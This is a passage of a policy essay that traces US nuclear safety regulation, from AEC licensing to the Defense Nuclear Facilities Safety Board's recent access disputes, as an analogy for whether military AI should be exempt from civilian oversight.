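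Armed forces can still take over civilian nuclear plants when a treaty excludes them. At the 2026 meeting, one party said it could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of a nuclear installation in an armed conflict. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) says Russia's presence at the Zaporizhzhia plant prevents Ukraine's authorities from exercising effective regulatory control.

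Nuclear safeguards are another kind of check, which IAEA inspectors use to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The inspectors do not judge whether a plant is safe. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The treaty does not require this of the five states it recognises as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. All five have voluntarily placed some or all of their civilian activities under safeguards but kept their military programmes out.

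In the United States, the government lists eligible facilities and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. Each year the agency reports a conclusion about the selected facilities, according to the NRC, the American civilian nuclear regulator. For 2018, the IAEA found that the safeguarded material in the five nuclear-weapon states had stayed in peaceful use "or had been withdrawn from safeguards", as their agreements allow. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* quotes this finding and adds that the agency does not publish the number of inspections it makes in those states. India, Pakistan and Israel are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors check only the items that each country has specified, according to the agency's *Safeguards agreements*.

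By the end of 2024, all but three states without nuclear weapons had brought the required safeguards agreements into force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. This wide coverage supports the case for military exclusions less than it seems to, because nearly all of these states accepted inspection of everything nuclear. They had promised to have no weapons programme, so they had none to exclude. Only a handful of states got a military exclusion, and the others resented it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Voluntary Offer Agreement* says the nuclear powers offered to accept inspections to calm fears that other countries' nuclear industries would be put at a commercial disadvantage by being inspected.

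IAEA nuclear safeguards failed in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited only the sites it had declared. The agency responded with an additional protocol that lets inspectors ask to see undeclared sites. By December 2021, the protocol was in force in 138 states, according to the Arms Control Association. An AI institute that sees only the models developers or ministries volunteer could similarly miss those they withhold.

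Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable doubted that an agency like the IAEA would suit AI. States developed nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, whereas private companies drive AI research and AI's risks span civilian and military uses.

### Defence's dependence on civilian AI

Cheverton's objection is practical. She argues that military exemptions cannot insulate defence from civilian rules, though she doesn't say the exemptions are unjustified. She worked for Britain's Ministry of Defence for fifteen years, and her main concern is that armed forces will lose useful tools.

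Armed forces buy from the same few companies as everyone else, so a competition ruling that broke up one of those companies would change what armed forces could buy. Privacy and copyright law can limit the data that developers train on. If legislators restrict police use of surveillance AI, fewer customers share the cost of developing it and intelligence agencies pay more. Rules on moving data across borders can also delay joint projects between allies.

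She therefore wants defence bodies to help write civilian rules, align their technical standards with civilian ones and use civilian tools for assessing risk. This would save money, and in aviation it could also make operations easier, because military and civilian aircraft share airspace.

NSPM-11 gives her some support, though it comes from an administration that strongly favours military freedom. It tells agencies to adapt commercial and open-source AI and to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. It also requires the rules for national security systems to be as consistent as possible with the civilian guidance in M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate".

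Her argument is right about what defence buys from the civilian market, but much less useful for what defence builds itself. Defence officials who join the civilian debate might also use that position to argue for weaker civilian rules.

### Which benefits need an exemption

Governments can address concerns about secrecy and expertise without exempting military AI from civilian oversight, by having security-cleared testers evaluate it under classified conditions with people who know combat. The Convention on Nuclear Safety takes a similar approach to power plants. Article 27 lets a government protect national security information under its own laws, but the government is still bound by the rest of the treaty. Anyone who receives such information must keep it confidential.

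To keep their freedom to act, armed forces need protection from orders to stop, at least during operations, but not from testing or from having to report failures. Even the protection from stop orders could be temporary. NSPM-11 requires agencies to drop contractors that repeatedly act against its policies, but lets agencies grant exceptions for up to a year if they report each one to the White House in writing within 30 days. A civilian AI law could let a defence minister suspend a rule in the same way.

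Keeping civilian institutes out of weapons work requires a second testing body, but that body could apply the same rules. Exempting defence from the rules is necessary only for winning wider agreement, and then only in the treaty itself. A government that has joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, for example, can still put its own weapons reactors under an outside regulator. The EU's AI Act is harder to classify because it is both binding law in each member state and a bargain between national governments.

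## How the United States came to have two nuclear safety regimes

The United States put its power reactors under an outside regulator but never did the same with the reactors that made material for weapons. Congress created this split in stages. In 1946 it made a single agency responsible for both making weapons and keeping that work safe. In 1954 it required private companies to get licences for their reactors, but the requirement did not cover the weapons plants. Most of the later difference between civilian and military oversight came from that licensing requirement. By 1977 power companies answered to a separate regulator, while the agency that made the weapons still judged its own safety.

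### From the Army to a civilian commission

From 1942 the US Army Corps of Engineers ran the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. It hired private companies to operate the government's plants, and the weapons complex has worked this way ever since. No outside body checked the project's safety, according to Offenhauer's (2009) Library of Congress history, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*. The project's leaders passed on what little their scientists knew about radiation and what the contractors knew about ordinary industrial and chemical hazards, and left much to the judgement of people at the plants. Probably no outsider could have done the checking in 1943, because almost everyone who understood the hazards worked for the project.

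After the war, Congress debated whether the Army should keep the atomic programme and decided against it. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by five civilians whom the President appointed and the Senate confirmed. The AEC took over the weapons complex in January 1947.

This put the nuclear weapons programme under civilian control but did not bring independent safety review. Section 6 of the Act authorised the commission to make bombs, and section 12 let the same commission set whatever safety standards it "may deem necessary or desirable". Contractors had to follow the commission's safety rules and accept frequent inspection by its employees, but the Act provided no safety inspector for the commission itself. A joint committee of Congress monitored the commission's work and could demand documents, but Offenhauer notes that this committee later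 became a champion of nuclear power.

Other parts of the Act favoured production. Each year the President had to decide how much plutonium and enriched uranium, the fissionable materials that bombs need, the commission would produce. Congress set no comparable target for safety. The head of the weapons division had to be a member of the armed forces. The military liaison committee, which represented the Army and Navy, could appeal the commission's actions to the service secretaries and through them to the President, but the commission's safety advisers had no such route. When one panel of advisers warned in 1948 that decades more of the same waste disposal would present "the gravest of problems", the commission was free to disregard it. The commission spent 70% of its money on weapons development in its first 15 years.

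The same caution applies to military AI, because defence ministries in most democracies already have civilian heads. A civilian minister can be firmly in charge of an army even if no one outside the ministry has tested the army's software.

### A licence for private reactors only

By the early 1950s American officials wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants, though the country did not urgently need the electricity. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), written by two historians then at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, attributes the hurry mostly to prestige and a fear that the Soviet Union would win the race to civilian nuclear power. The 1946 Act was an obstacle because it had given the government a near-monopoly on the technology.

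In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, Congress ended the government's monopoly on reactors and chose licensing to control dangerous machines that the government would no longer own. Section 101 made it a crime to build, own or acquire a reactor without a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, with up to five years in prison for a wilful violation. Section 110 exempted facilities that companies built or ran under contract for the commission. The commission did not need a licence either, because the Act required one of any "person" and defined that term to exclude the commission.

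The exemption therefore depended on who owned a reactor and who was paying for the work. Companies such as DuPont needed no licence to operate weapons plants for the government, but would have needed one to run their own power reactors. Other government agencies counted as persons and could need licences, although the Defense Department did not need one for a reactor the President had authorised for military purposes. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) describes essentially the same exemption in current law, with the Department of Energy in the commission's place.

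Offenhauer's account suggests that Congress never seriously considered licensing the weapons plants. Legislators saw a licence as a condition for letting private firms handle nuclear material, and the government already owned those plants.

A power company needed permission first to build a plant and then to load fuel. It described the proposed site, design and safety features in an application, which AEC staff and a panel of outside experts reviewed separately. If the commissioners found "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run there without undue risk, they issued a construction permit. The company could not load fuel until the commission found that the finished plant matched the application and met the rules. A commercial licence lasted at most forty years, and the commission could revoke it if the company had lied in its application or broken the licence's terms.

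Before licensing a commercial power plant, the commission also had to publish a notice once a week for four weeks and write to nearby towns and utilities. Section 189 required it to grant a hearing to anyone who requested one and whose interests the licence might affect, and the losing side could go to court.

Congress had already provided for secrecy, which might seem to make all this impossible for weapons work. For cases involving classified information, Section 181 required the commission to devise parallel procedures that would protect the secrets while taking away as few of the parties' rights as possible. Section 188 provided for urgent production by letting the commission take over a plant and keep it running if it had revoked the plant's licence but needed its output. Congress could have licensed the weapons plants on similar terms, though nobody can say how well those terms would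 have worked at a bomb factory.

A better objection to the idea is that in 1954 only the AEC could issue licences, so it would have been licensing itself. The permit alone would not have meant much, but the hearings and court review that came with it might have mattered, because they would have let outsiders question the commission's decisions.

### Loose civilian rules at first

For several years the licence made little practical difference. Civilian standards were about as loose as those at the weapons plants. In both cases the commission judged each reactor separately, relying on whatever its experts could agree on, and it often consulted the same committee of reactor experts.

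Part of the reason was that engineers did not yet know how radiation would affect the metals in a reactor, or how best to limit people's exposure after a large accident. Companies were also proposing several quite different designs, so a detailed rule written for one might have made no sense for another. The chairman of the expert committee told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

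The commission was also trying to get an industry started. In 1955 it offered companies research help and seven years' free use of government-owned nuclear fuel. One commissioner, Willard Libby, worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The Act required the commission to impose only the minimum regulation on reactors that were still demonstrating their commercial value.

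A reactor in Michigan showed how far promoting nuclear power could affect a safety decision. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces more fuel than it consumes, on the shore of Lake Erie. The commission granted the construction permit despite the expert committee's reservations, and Walker and Wellock describe the bitter quarrel with the joint congressional committee that followed. A licensing system run by the industry's main promoter was not independent, but it did require the commission to make a formal decision on a particular reactor, which critics could then attack.

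### What licensing changed

Licensing gradually forced the commission to write down its standards. When it rejected an application, or a neighbour opposed one, the commission had to explain what it required and why, and expert consensus was hard to defend in public. During the 1960s it worked on rules for radiation exposure, the strength of the vessel that holds the reactor core, and emergency cooling. In 1962 it put its criteria for choosing reactor sites into binding federal regulations, with numerical measures. It published proposed regulations for comment before adopting them, and added guides to help companies and inspectors tell whether a plant complied.

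Licensing also required staff. In 1961 the commission separated its regulatory staff from the staff who ran its own operations, and gave the regulators a director who reported straight to the commissioners. Offenhauer counts only eight small power reactors ordered before 1966, and 52 on order by November of that year. Each needed a review before construction and another before operation, so the commission hired more reviewers.

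In 1957 Congress limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents and, in the same law, required a public hearing on every reactor application. At first the hearings were friendly and helped companies win over local communities. By the early 1970s opponents of nuclear power were using them, along with petitions and lawsuits, to delay construction and raise costs. Some opponents had serious concerns about accidents and waste, but many also wanted to stop the industry altogether, and a slow hearing helped them do that even if it revealed no fault.

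This drawback of external regulation supports one of the arguments for exempting defence. A government that needs plutonium by a certain date has good reason to fear a procedure that any determined opponent can prolong. It is less certain how much hearings contributed to the industry's decline. American utilities ordered no reactors for about three decades after 1978, but Offenhauer attributes the halt to general public opposition and the high cost of nuclear power, and hearings were only one part of that opposition and that cost.

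There is a fairly strong case that licensing drove civilian and military nuclear safety apart. A separate regulator cannot explain the split, because the same commission was responsible for both until 1975. Secrecy and pressure to produce weapons had existed since 1942, so they help explain why safety practice at the weapons plants stayed much the same, but not why civilian practice changed. The commission had other influences, including the navy's reactor programme, whose lead it followed in relying more on written standards. But it was licensing that made the commission apply such standards to private companies and defend them to critics.

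The 1954 exemption deprived the weapons plants of little protection at first, because the civilian safety rules were weak. As those rules improved, the plants missed out on more protection every year, even though Congress never changed the exemption. The same could happen with an exemption for military AI if American legislators later made civilian testing compulsory and left the exemption in place.

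### Safety orders at the weapons plants

The weapons side did have safety standards. In 1959 the commission grouped its specialists in radiation, fire and industrial safety in an Operational Safety Division, and its staff collected their standards in a manual. The commission mostly issued these standards as "orders" and "directives", which it wrote into the contracts of the companies running the plants.

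An order could set the same requirements as a civilian regulation and still have much less force. The hearing rights in section 189 covered licences and rules for licensees, and the weapons contractors were not licensees. So the commission could issue, weaken or drop an order without telling the public, and nobody outside the commission had a right to a hearing. The staff were also slow to write orders. Meanwhile, contractors relied on their own experience, and the commission did not systematically ask them what they had learned.

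Even when a contract included a safety order, the contractor might not follow it. According to Offenhauer, contractors tended to treat safety orders as "goals" to meet over time.

Suppose a contractor at a plutonium plant fell behind on an order about fire protection. The commission had too few qualified inspectors, so it might not find out. If it did, it could dismiss the company under the contract. But dismissal would interrupt production, and the President had told the commission how much material to produce that year. Few other companies knew how to run such a plant. The contractor could work this out too, so the threat of dismissal was not very convincing.

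A power company was in a weaker position. If the AEC suspended its licence, the company lost the income from its plant, but the AEC's plutonium production was unaffected. The AEC still had some reason to be lenient because it wanted nuclear power to succeed, but it did not depend on any one utility to meet its own targets.

The evidence about contractors has limits. Offenhauer took the remark about "goals" from an article published in 1997, long after the period it describes, and she does not say how many orders contractors broke or how serious the breaches were. She also wrote her history for the safety board that Congress later created to oversee these sites, which had some interest in making the earlier arrangements look bad. But the explanation also rests on the statutes, which show that the commission was responsible for both production and safety and that the contractors had no licence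 to lose.

The Defense Department depends less on any one AI supplier than the AEC did on its contractors. It has agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, and its treatment of Anthropic showed that it is willing to drop one. But that dispute was about what the military could do with the model, so it does not show whether the department would give up a useful model over a safety fault.

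### One safety measure under both regimes

A containment building is a strong, sealed structure around a reactor, meant to hold radioactive material inside if the reactor or its pipes fail. The alternative is to build the reactor far from where people live and filter the air from its building. The commission's reactor safety committee considered containment at its first meeting in 1947, and over the next decade it reached different answers for military and commercial reactors.

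The committee accepted distance and filters as safeguards for the early large production reactors, which made plutonium. The Army had already built three of these reactors at Hanford, a site in Washington state that covers nearly 600 square miles. The committee later called for containment at commercial power reactors, partly because it had studied the worst accidents it thought credible. Commercial plants used containment from the mid-1950s.

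Much of this difference was reasonable. A weapons reactor could stand in the middle of an enormous government reservation, whereas a power company wanted its reactor near its customers. The same accident would endanger many more people near Detroit than at Hanford. However, distance does not protect the workers at the plant, and filters help only if the contaminated air passes through them.

The two regimes also differed in what happened after the experts gave their opinion. If a power company in 1960 had wanted to save money by leaving out the containment building, it would have had to show its design to the commission's staff and the expert committee, which would probably have objected. The commissioners could still have approved the plan, as they did with the Michigan reactor, but only openly, after a public hearing, and a court could have reviewed the decision. If the company had promised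 a containment building and then not built one, it could not lawfully have received its operating licence, because the finished plant would not have matched the application.

Nobody had to apply for permission to run the Hanford reactors. The commission did not have to follow the committee's advice or respond to it, and there was no licensing hearing where a farmer living downwind could ask why the reactors had no containment. Every civilian licence could be amended when the rules changed, so new safety requirements could be applied to old power plants. The commission could have ordered changes at Hanford at any time, but no procedure required it to reconsider operating without containment when expert opinion began to favour it. The last of the three wartime reactors ran until 1968.

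Distance and filters may well have been the right choice for Hanford in 1947. The weakness was that the organisation that needed the plutonium also decided whether the distance was great enough, and outsiders could not make it justify its decision.

### The split of 1974 and the Department of Energy

By the early 1970s many people thought the AEC was too close to the nuclear power industry to regulate it. Senator Abraham Ribicoff, whose committee handled the bill to break up the AEC, said it was difficult to tell "where the commission ends and the industry begins". President Ford signed the bill, the Energy Reorganization Act, on October 11, 1974. The AEC's two successors opened on January 19, 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), a history of the break-up.

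The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over civilian safety, along with the AEC's licensing staff and regulations. It was not responsible for promoting nuclear power or making weapons. The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took over the weapons complex, the naval reactor programme and energy research. It also became responsible for safety at the weapons plants, because Congress created no equivalent of the NRC for defence. The weapons side lost some expert help when the reactor safety committee went to the NRC, where it soon dealt almost entirely with civilian plants.

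Ribicoff's argument applied at least as well to weapons. The AEC had only encouraged private companies to build power reactors, but it made weapons itself, under orders from the President. If promoting an industry gave the agency a conflict of interest in regulating it, running the weapons plants must have given it a greater one.

Congress probably left the weapons plants alone because few people were complaining about them. Offenhauer writes that before the mid-1980s the only weapons safety issue to attract much attention was fallout from above-ground tests, and that concern faded after a treaty banned them in 1963. Civilian plants had gone through years of public licensing hearings, where opponents questioned witnesses and reporters could listen, and this helped create the pressure for an independent regulator. The weapons plants had no licences, so they had produced much less of the public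 argument that might have led Congress to reform them.

Even under the new boundary, the NRC licensed some government-owned facilities, including a few that operated for the military, although none of them made weapons. So a civilian regulator could work with military users in at least some cases. Those cases are weaker evidence of how it would have managed at a plutonium plant, where delays could have affected the supply of warheads.

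ERDA lasted less than three years. After the oil embargo of 1973, President Carter wanted one department to plan the country's energy supply, and on October 1, 1977, ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy. Nuclear safety was not the reason for the change. The law required the department to assure public health and safety and gave it the power to set and enforce nuclear safety requirements, but did not specify how it should do so at plants it ran itself. The department inherited the commission's orders and often copied NRC standards into them, but chose which ones to copy. The National Academy of Sciences later concluded that Congress had given the department "nearly complete discretion" over how to protect the public.

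## What self-regulation did at US weapons sites, and the oversight added in 1988

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Hanford's last operating plutonium reactor had a graphite core, like Chernobyl's, and no containment building. The Department of Energy had judged the safety of its own weapons plants since 1977, but after Chernobyl it asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the reactors that made weapons material.

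### What reviewers found

The academy's committee reported in October 1987 that the department relied almost entirely on its contractors to find safety problems and propose remedies. This was partly because the contractors knew more about the reactors than the department's staff. Self-regulation often meant that a company judged its own work and the department accepted its conclusions. The committee recommended outside review.

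The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had been recommending the same thing since 1981. From 1980 it produced more than 60 reports and testimonies on serious environmental, safety and health problems at Department of Energy sites, according to its *The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board’s First Year of Operation* (1991). In *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1988), GAO asked the department to identify which commercial nuclear standards should apply to its plants and to justify any it did not meet. The department took almost four years to set up a formal process for this.

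Meanwhile the plants were closing. Hanford's last plutonium reactor stopped in January 1987 for safety improvements and never restarted. The reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina stopped in the spring of 1988, which left the country with no source of new tritium, a radioactive gas used in warheads. Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium bomb parts, stopped plutonium work in November 1989.

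Five months earlier, federal agents had raided Rocky Flats to look for evidence of environmental crimes. The plant's contractor, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid a fine of $18.5 million. The agents could enter because ordinary environmental law covered the plant. A court had ruled in 1984 that the federal hazardous waste law applied to the department's weapons sites. The charges concerned waste and water pollution, so the raid is poor evidence about how safely the plant handled plutonium. But other reviewers found problems with plutonium handling too. About 62 pounds of it had collected in the ventilation ducts, several times the amount in the Nagasaki bomb. Enough plutonium in one place can start a nuclear chain reaction, but the department had not studied the buildup properly.

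The most expensive legacy is at Hanford, where 177 underground tanks hold about 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste. Dozens have probably leaked, and in 1990 reviewers worried that some might explode. In 2025 the Energy Department estimated that the rest of the clean-up would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion.

### How much of the harm came from missing oversight

Outside oversight could not have prevented all of this. The engineers who built the first Hanford tanks in 1943 and 1944 were racing to build a bomb and meant the tanks to be temporary. No regulator in 1944 could have told them how such waste would behave over decades.

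But wartime haste explains only the early years. Six of Hanford's nine plutonium reactors were built after the war, and most of its waste was produced then too. The operators knew by the end of the 1950s that tanks were leaking, yet they kept building tanks with a single steel wall until 1964. The Cold War was urgent too, but somebody outside the programme could at least have asked whether adding a second wall would have delayed plutonium production.

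A fairer test compares the weapons plants with commercial plants in the same year, when both could draw on the same knowledge. In 1990, reviewers found that some standards at four weapons sites were missing, inconsistent or less specific than the civilian regulator's. They also found that reactor operators and their supervisors at Savannah River were inadequately trained. Haste in 1943 cannot explain either finding, and commercial plants already had better practices.

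Waste is harder to compare, because power stations never dissolved spent fuel in acid to extract plutonium, as Hanford did. One commercial plant, at West Valley in New York, did this from 1966 to 1972. It had a licence from the AEC but still left about 600,000 gallons of highly radioactive liquid for the government to clean up. So a 1960s licence would probably not have prevented most of Hanford's clean-up cost. The failures of the 1980s, such as poor training and vague standards, are stronger evidence against self-regulation than the clean-up cost, which critics usually cite.

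### The argument over disarmament

By 1988 most members of Congress agreed that the weapons plants needed some outside check, but they disagreed about how strong it should be. Offenhauer records that some policymakers thought full regulation would amount to "unilateral disarmament". A regulator with the power to stop work could delay it and raise costs in the name of safety. Nobody yet knew how many warheads the country would need after the Cold War, so officials wanted to stay free to produce them. Many also doubted that ordinary regulation suited such unusual technical work.

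The fear that outside oversight would stop weapons production had some basis. After the raid and the shutdown, Rocky Flats never went back to making bomb parts, and for years the United States had no plant that could make them in quantity. But self-regulation had not protected production either. The Savannah River reactors stopped in 1988 without an order from any outside regulator, because their problems had accumulated until the department itself could not justify running them. An outside regulator might have caused more stoppages, but perhaps they would have been shorter.

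Supporters of outside oversight had a political argument as well as a safety one. Chernobyl and the news about the weapons plants had alarmed the public, and policymakers recognised that they could not keep a nuclear arsenal without public support. Congress therefore looked for an oversight body that the public would find credible but that lacked the power to stop production.

### How the safety board works

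As a result, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in September 1988, and the board began work in October 1989. The law provides for five members, all nuclear safety experts, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The board reviews safety standards, investigates dangerous events and practices, analyses operating data, examines the designs of new plants, and makes recommendations.

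The energy secretary must give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information it considers necessary. The secretary may deny access to an individual who lacks a security clearance or does not need the access for their work. The board can also issue subpoenas, hold public hearings and require the department to report to it.

When the board finds a serious problem, it can send the secretary a formal recommendation, after considering whether the remedy is technically and economically feasible. The secretary must answer the recommendation but does not have to accept it. Both documents become public unless they contain classified information or concern an imminent or severe threat. If the secretary accepts, the department must write a plan and carry it out within a year, or explain the delay to Congress.

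In one of its first cases, in 1990, the board found that the department did not know enough about what was in Hanford's waste tanks and recommended that it find out. The department produced a plan, but the board judged it inadequate and issued further recommendations to correct it. A licensing authority could have refused permission to continue, whereas the board could only keep making public recommendations.

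The board cannot fine anyone, close a plant or delay construction. It does not oversee warhead design, the navy's reactors or the transport of nuclear explosives. It provides independent oversight, and the secretary's duty to reply strengthens that oversight.

### What the board changed

In its first year the board issued seven sets of recommendations. Besides the tanks, they covered operator training at Savannah River, the plutonium in the ducts at Rocky Flats, and the gaps between the department's standards and civilian ones. Later it persuaded the department to adopt "integrated safety management," under which managers plan for hazards as part of each job instead of leaving them to a separate safety office.

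Offenhauer reports that successive secretaries accepted every one of the board's formal recommendations for twenty years. That is a remarkable record for a body with no power to compel, but it should be discounted somewhat. The board commissioned her history, and a secretary can accept a recommendation and then take years to carry it out. The weapons complex also stopped producing new warheads in 1992, so for most of those years safety had much less production to compete with.

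Some of the board's influence is also hard to trace. GAO found that the department changed its earthquake safety programme at Savannah River after talking with board members, who had made no formal recommendation. The change may well have made the site safer, but the public could not see what the concern was or comment on it, and the department had no duty to produce a plan. The board then had only 10 technical staff, and it hired two employees of a department contractor to study the Hanford tanks because they knew the subject best. An AI oversight body would have the same difficulty finding independent experts if most of the people who understood a military model worked for its developer.

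The department has not always accepted the board's recommendations. In 2019 the board made one on the safety of the tritium facilities at Savannah River, where an earthquake could start a fire and expose nearby workers. The department rejected it, and the board then required an annual report on improvements there. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that makes plutonium cores for warheads, the board has long wanted ventilation systems that would keep working in an accident and filter the air. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) explains that the department prefers passive systems, which may let unfiltered air escape. A civilian regulator could have made the systems the board wanted a condition of the licence.

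Old plants can also keep using old standards. The department published a newer standard for analysing accident hazards in 2014, and in December 2024 the board asked when facilities still using the 1994 version would change over. The department, which regards the older method as acceptable, replied that it had no overall schedule and would decide case by case (Department of Energy, 2026). There may be good reasons to keep the older method, such as avoiding an expensive new analysis at a plant that is about to close, but the department alone decides whether those reasons are sufficient.

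### The debate over full regulation, 1995 to 2000

By the mid-1990s warhead production had stopped and the argument about disarmament had lost some of its force. In December 1995 a committee advising the department recommended that an outside body regulate safety at essentially all of its nuclear facilities. The committee argued, much as Ribicoff had in 1974, that people would not trust an agency to judge its own plants. A year later the department agreed in principle and proposed to transfer safety regulation to the NRC in stages.

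The two agencies tried the idea at three sites, where NRC staff examined facilities as if they were going to license them. The staff concluded that the NRC could regulate them without major changes to most of the buildings. The department was more worried about the cost of the change and the overlapping duties of several regulators, and in 1999 it gave up the plan. None of the three facilities made warheads, so the trials could not show whether the NRC could have regulated a bomb plant.

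The safety board also opposed the change for defence facilities, arguing that licensing would cost a great deal and add little to what the board already achieved. The argument was reasonable while every secretary accepted the board's recommendations, but it depended on future secretaries continuing to cooperate. The board also had a stake in the outcome, since it faced abolition.

Congress made one exception in 1998, when it gave the NRC authority over a new plant at Savannah River that would turn surplus weapons plutonium into fuel for power stations. The NRC approved construction in 2005, so secrecy about weapons plutonium did not prevent it from reviewing the design. But the department abandoned the half-built plant in 2018 because of its cost, so the NRC never regulated it in operation.

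### Order 140.1

In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which changed how its staff and contractors dealt with the board. The deputy secretary said the old manual had blurred the difference between the department, which owns and regulates the plants, and the board, which advises it. Board staff soon testified that they were having trouble getting information, including some about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos (Insurance Journal, 2018). Department officials denied that their approach to safety had changed.

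Congress amended the law in December 2019 to confirm the board's access, and the department replaced Order 140.1 six months later. GAO concluded in *DOE and the Safety Board Should Collaborate to Develop a Written Agreement* (2020) that the order had been inconsistent with the law even before the amendment, because it restricted access in ways the law did not. GAO also found it inconsistent with long-standing practice at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. The two agencies signed a written agreement in 2022.

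The safeguards did work, but Congress took about nineteen months to correct an order that the department had written on its own authority.

### The decline since 2025

The board depends on presidents to fill its seats. It lost its quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to act, in January 2025, when only two of its five members remained, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). The Alliance for Nuclear Accountability (2025), a network of campaign groups, said a temporary legal provision let those two keep acting for up to a year. Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reported that Thomas Summers finished his second term on October 18, 2025, leaving Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027, as the only member.

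GAO had warned that a board with only one member could not hold hearings or issue formal recommendations, which are the main thing the secretary must answer. Summers had delegated some authority to the staff, including the power to require reports, and the inspectors kept working. But officials told GAO that the department might take technical letters less seriously without a full board behind them.

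The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) must tell Congress every six months which of its requests for information the secretary of energy has refused. In July 2025 it had none to report (DNFSB, 2025). The following January it reported delays but still no formal refusals (DNFSB, 2026). By July 2026 the board listed eight explicit refusals in a letter to Congress and described its access problems as the most significant in its history (DNFSB, 2026).

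From October 2025, a growing number of requests from the board's staff went unmet, and in January and February 2026 the department withdrew some of the staff's long-standing access. Some of the refusals stem from a later memorandum, dated March 10, 2026, in which two senior department officials told site managers to check with headquarters before answering requests that might exceed the board's authority. The officials argued that the department is responsible for the plants and must protect its internal deliberations, and that the board may review only standards currently in force and has no authority over warhead safety. In an April letter, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) attached the memorandum and disputed it point by point.

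The board has the stronger legal argument on most points. The law gives it access to what "the Board considers necessary", which leaves little room for the department to decide. When Congress amended the law in 2019, it barred the board from publishing "deliberative process information", which would make little sense if the board could not see any. The law excludes warhead safety from the board's functions, but the next sentence, which the officials left out, gives the board access to any information about warheads that it needs for its work. The officials' point about ordinary buildings is stronger, because the board has no authority over a site's non-nuclear facilities. But if the department blacks out whatever it considers irrelevant, as it has in reports from its Nevada site, the board cannot check what the department removed.

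At Pantex, the board's staff wanted to examine the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives, where stray electricity could be very dangerous. They asked for 33 documents. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the department's weapons agency, met with them twice, then stopped cooperating while it considered whether the board had jurisdiction over the subject. By July, the board had reported that it could not carry out the review.

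Some department officials also gave the lack of a quorum as a reason for not replying. The board answered that the duty to cooperate does not depend on how many members the board has. Even so, a president who dislikes such a body can leave its seats empty, and the agency it oversees can then cite the vacancies as a reason not to cooperate.

The department's account is more favourable. It reports that in the year to September 2025 it gave the board over 3,000 documents in response to 181 requests, and completed 13 required reports. Those figures come mostly from before the worst of the dispute, and a count of documents cannot show whether the important ones were included. The department also did not cause all of the board's weaknesses. Earlier reviewers had found that quarrels among board members damaged the board's planning and performance, although by September 2025 the board had fully dealt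 with 36 of the reviewers' 41 recommendations.

At the end of 2026 the board still existed, though much reduced. At a November briefing, critics of the department said the White House had not nominated enough members (Arms Control Association, *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight*, 2026). The board's access to the Nevada site was still restricted that month (Neugeboren, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, 2026). The staff could still find problems and publicise them. They reported two near misses in August at the underground waste site in New Mexico (ExchangeMonitor, *WIPP experienced 'near misses' in August, DNFSB says*, 2026). The board also drew attention to a June fire at Los Alamos in a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle plutonium. It was the fourth preventable fire of this kind since 2023, and most of the plant's glove boxes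 lacked the required automatic fire suppression (Horwath, *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*, 2026).

The weakening comes as production increases. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* reports that the weapons agency has its largest workload since the Cold War and has cut its federal staff. Los Alamos has a target of 30 plutonium cores a year by 2030. In its October 2025 review, the board found that the department was putting new capabilities there ahead of safety improvements to the building. Congress was worried about this conflict between safety and production in 1988. The board's good years came when there was little production, so they are a poor guide to how well advice alone works under pressure to produce.

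The department is also changing its rules. In August 2026 it announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 of its operating directives and cancelled four. It presented this as a move from following procedures to judging contractors by performance. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter asking the department's inspector general to investigate, whose signatories were concerned that the changes weaken safety protections and end standard reporting of accidents and injuries. Performance can be a sensible measure of a contractor's everyday work, but it is less useful for judging the risk of rare disasters, because a plant may perform well for thirty years before one happens.

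Any comparison of the two regimes has to allow for the fact that civilian regulation is loosening too. The NRC is revising 47 regulations. In July 2026 it proposed dropping the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", according to the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). The Energy Department has been considering the same change for its own workers. The NRC published its proposal for anyone to read and criticise, whereas the Energy Department did not show its drafts even to the safety board, which had asked for them by December 2025 and was still waiting in July.

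Nearby residents also have less say. In August the department reorganised the citizens' board that had advised it on the Hanford clean-up for more than thirty years. The people involved had not agreed to the change, and the White House will choose the advisers (*‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford*, The Spokesman-Review, 2026).

### New reactors outside the civilian regulator

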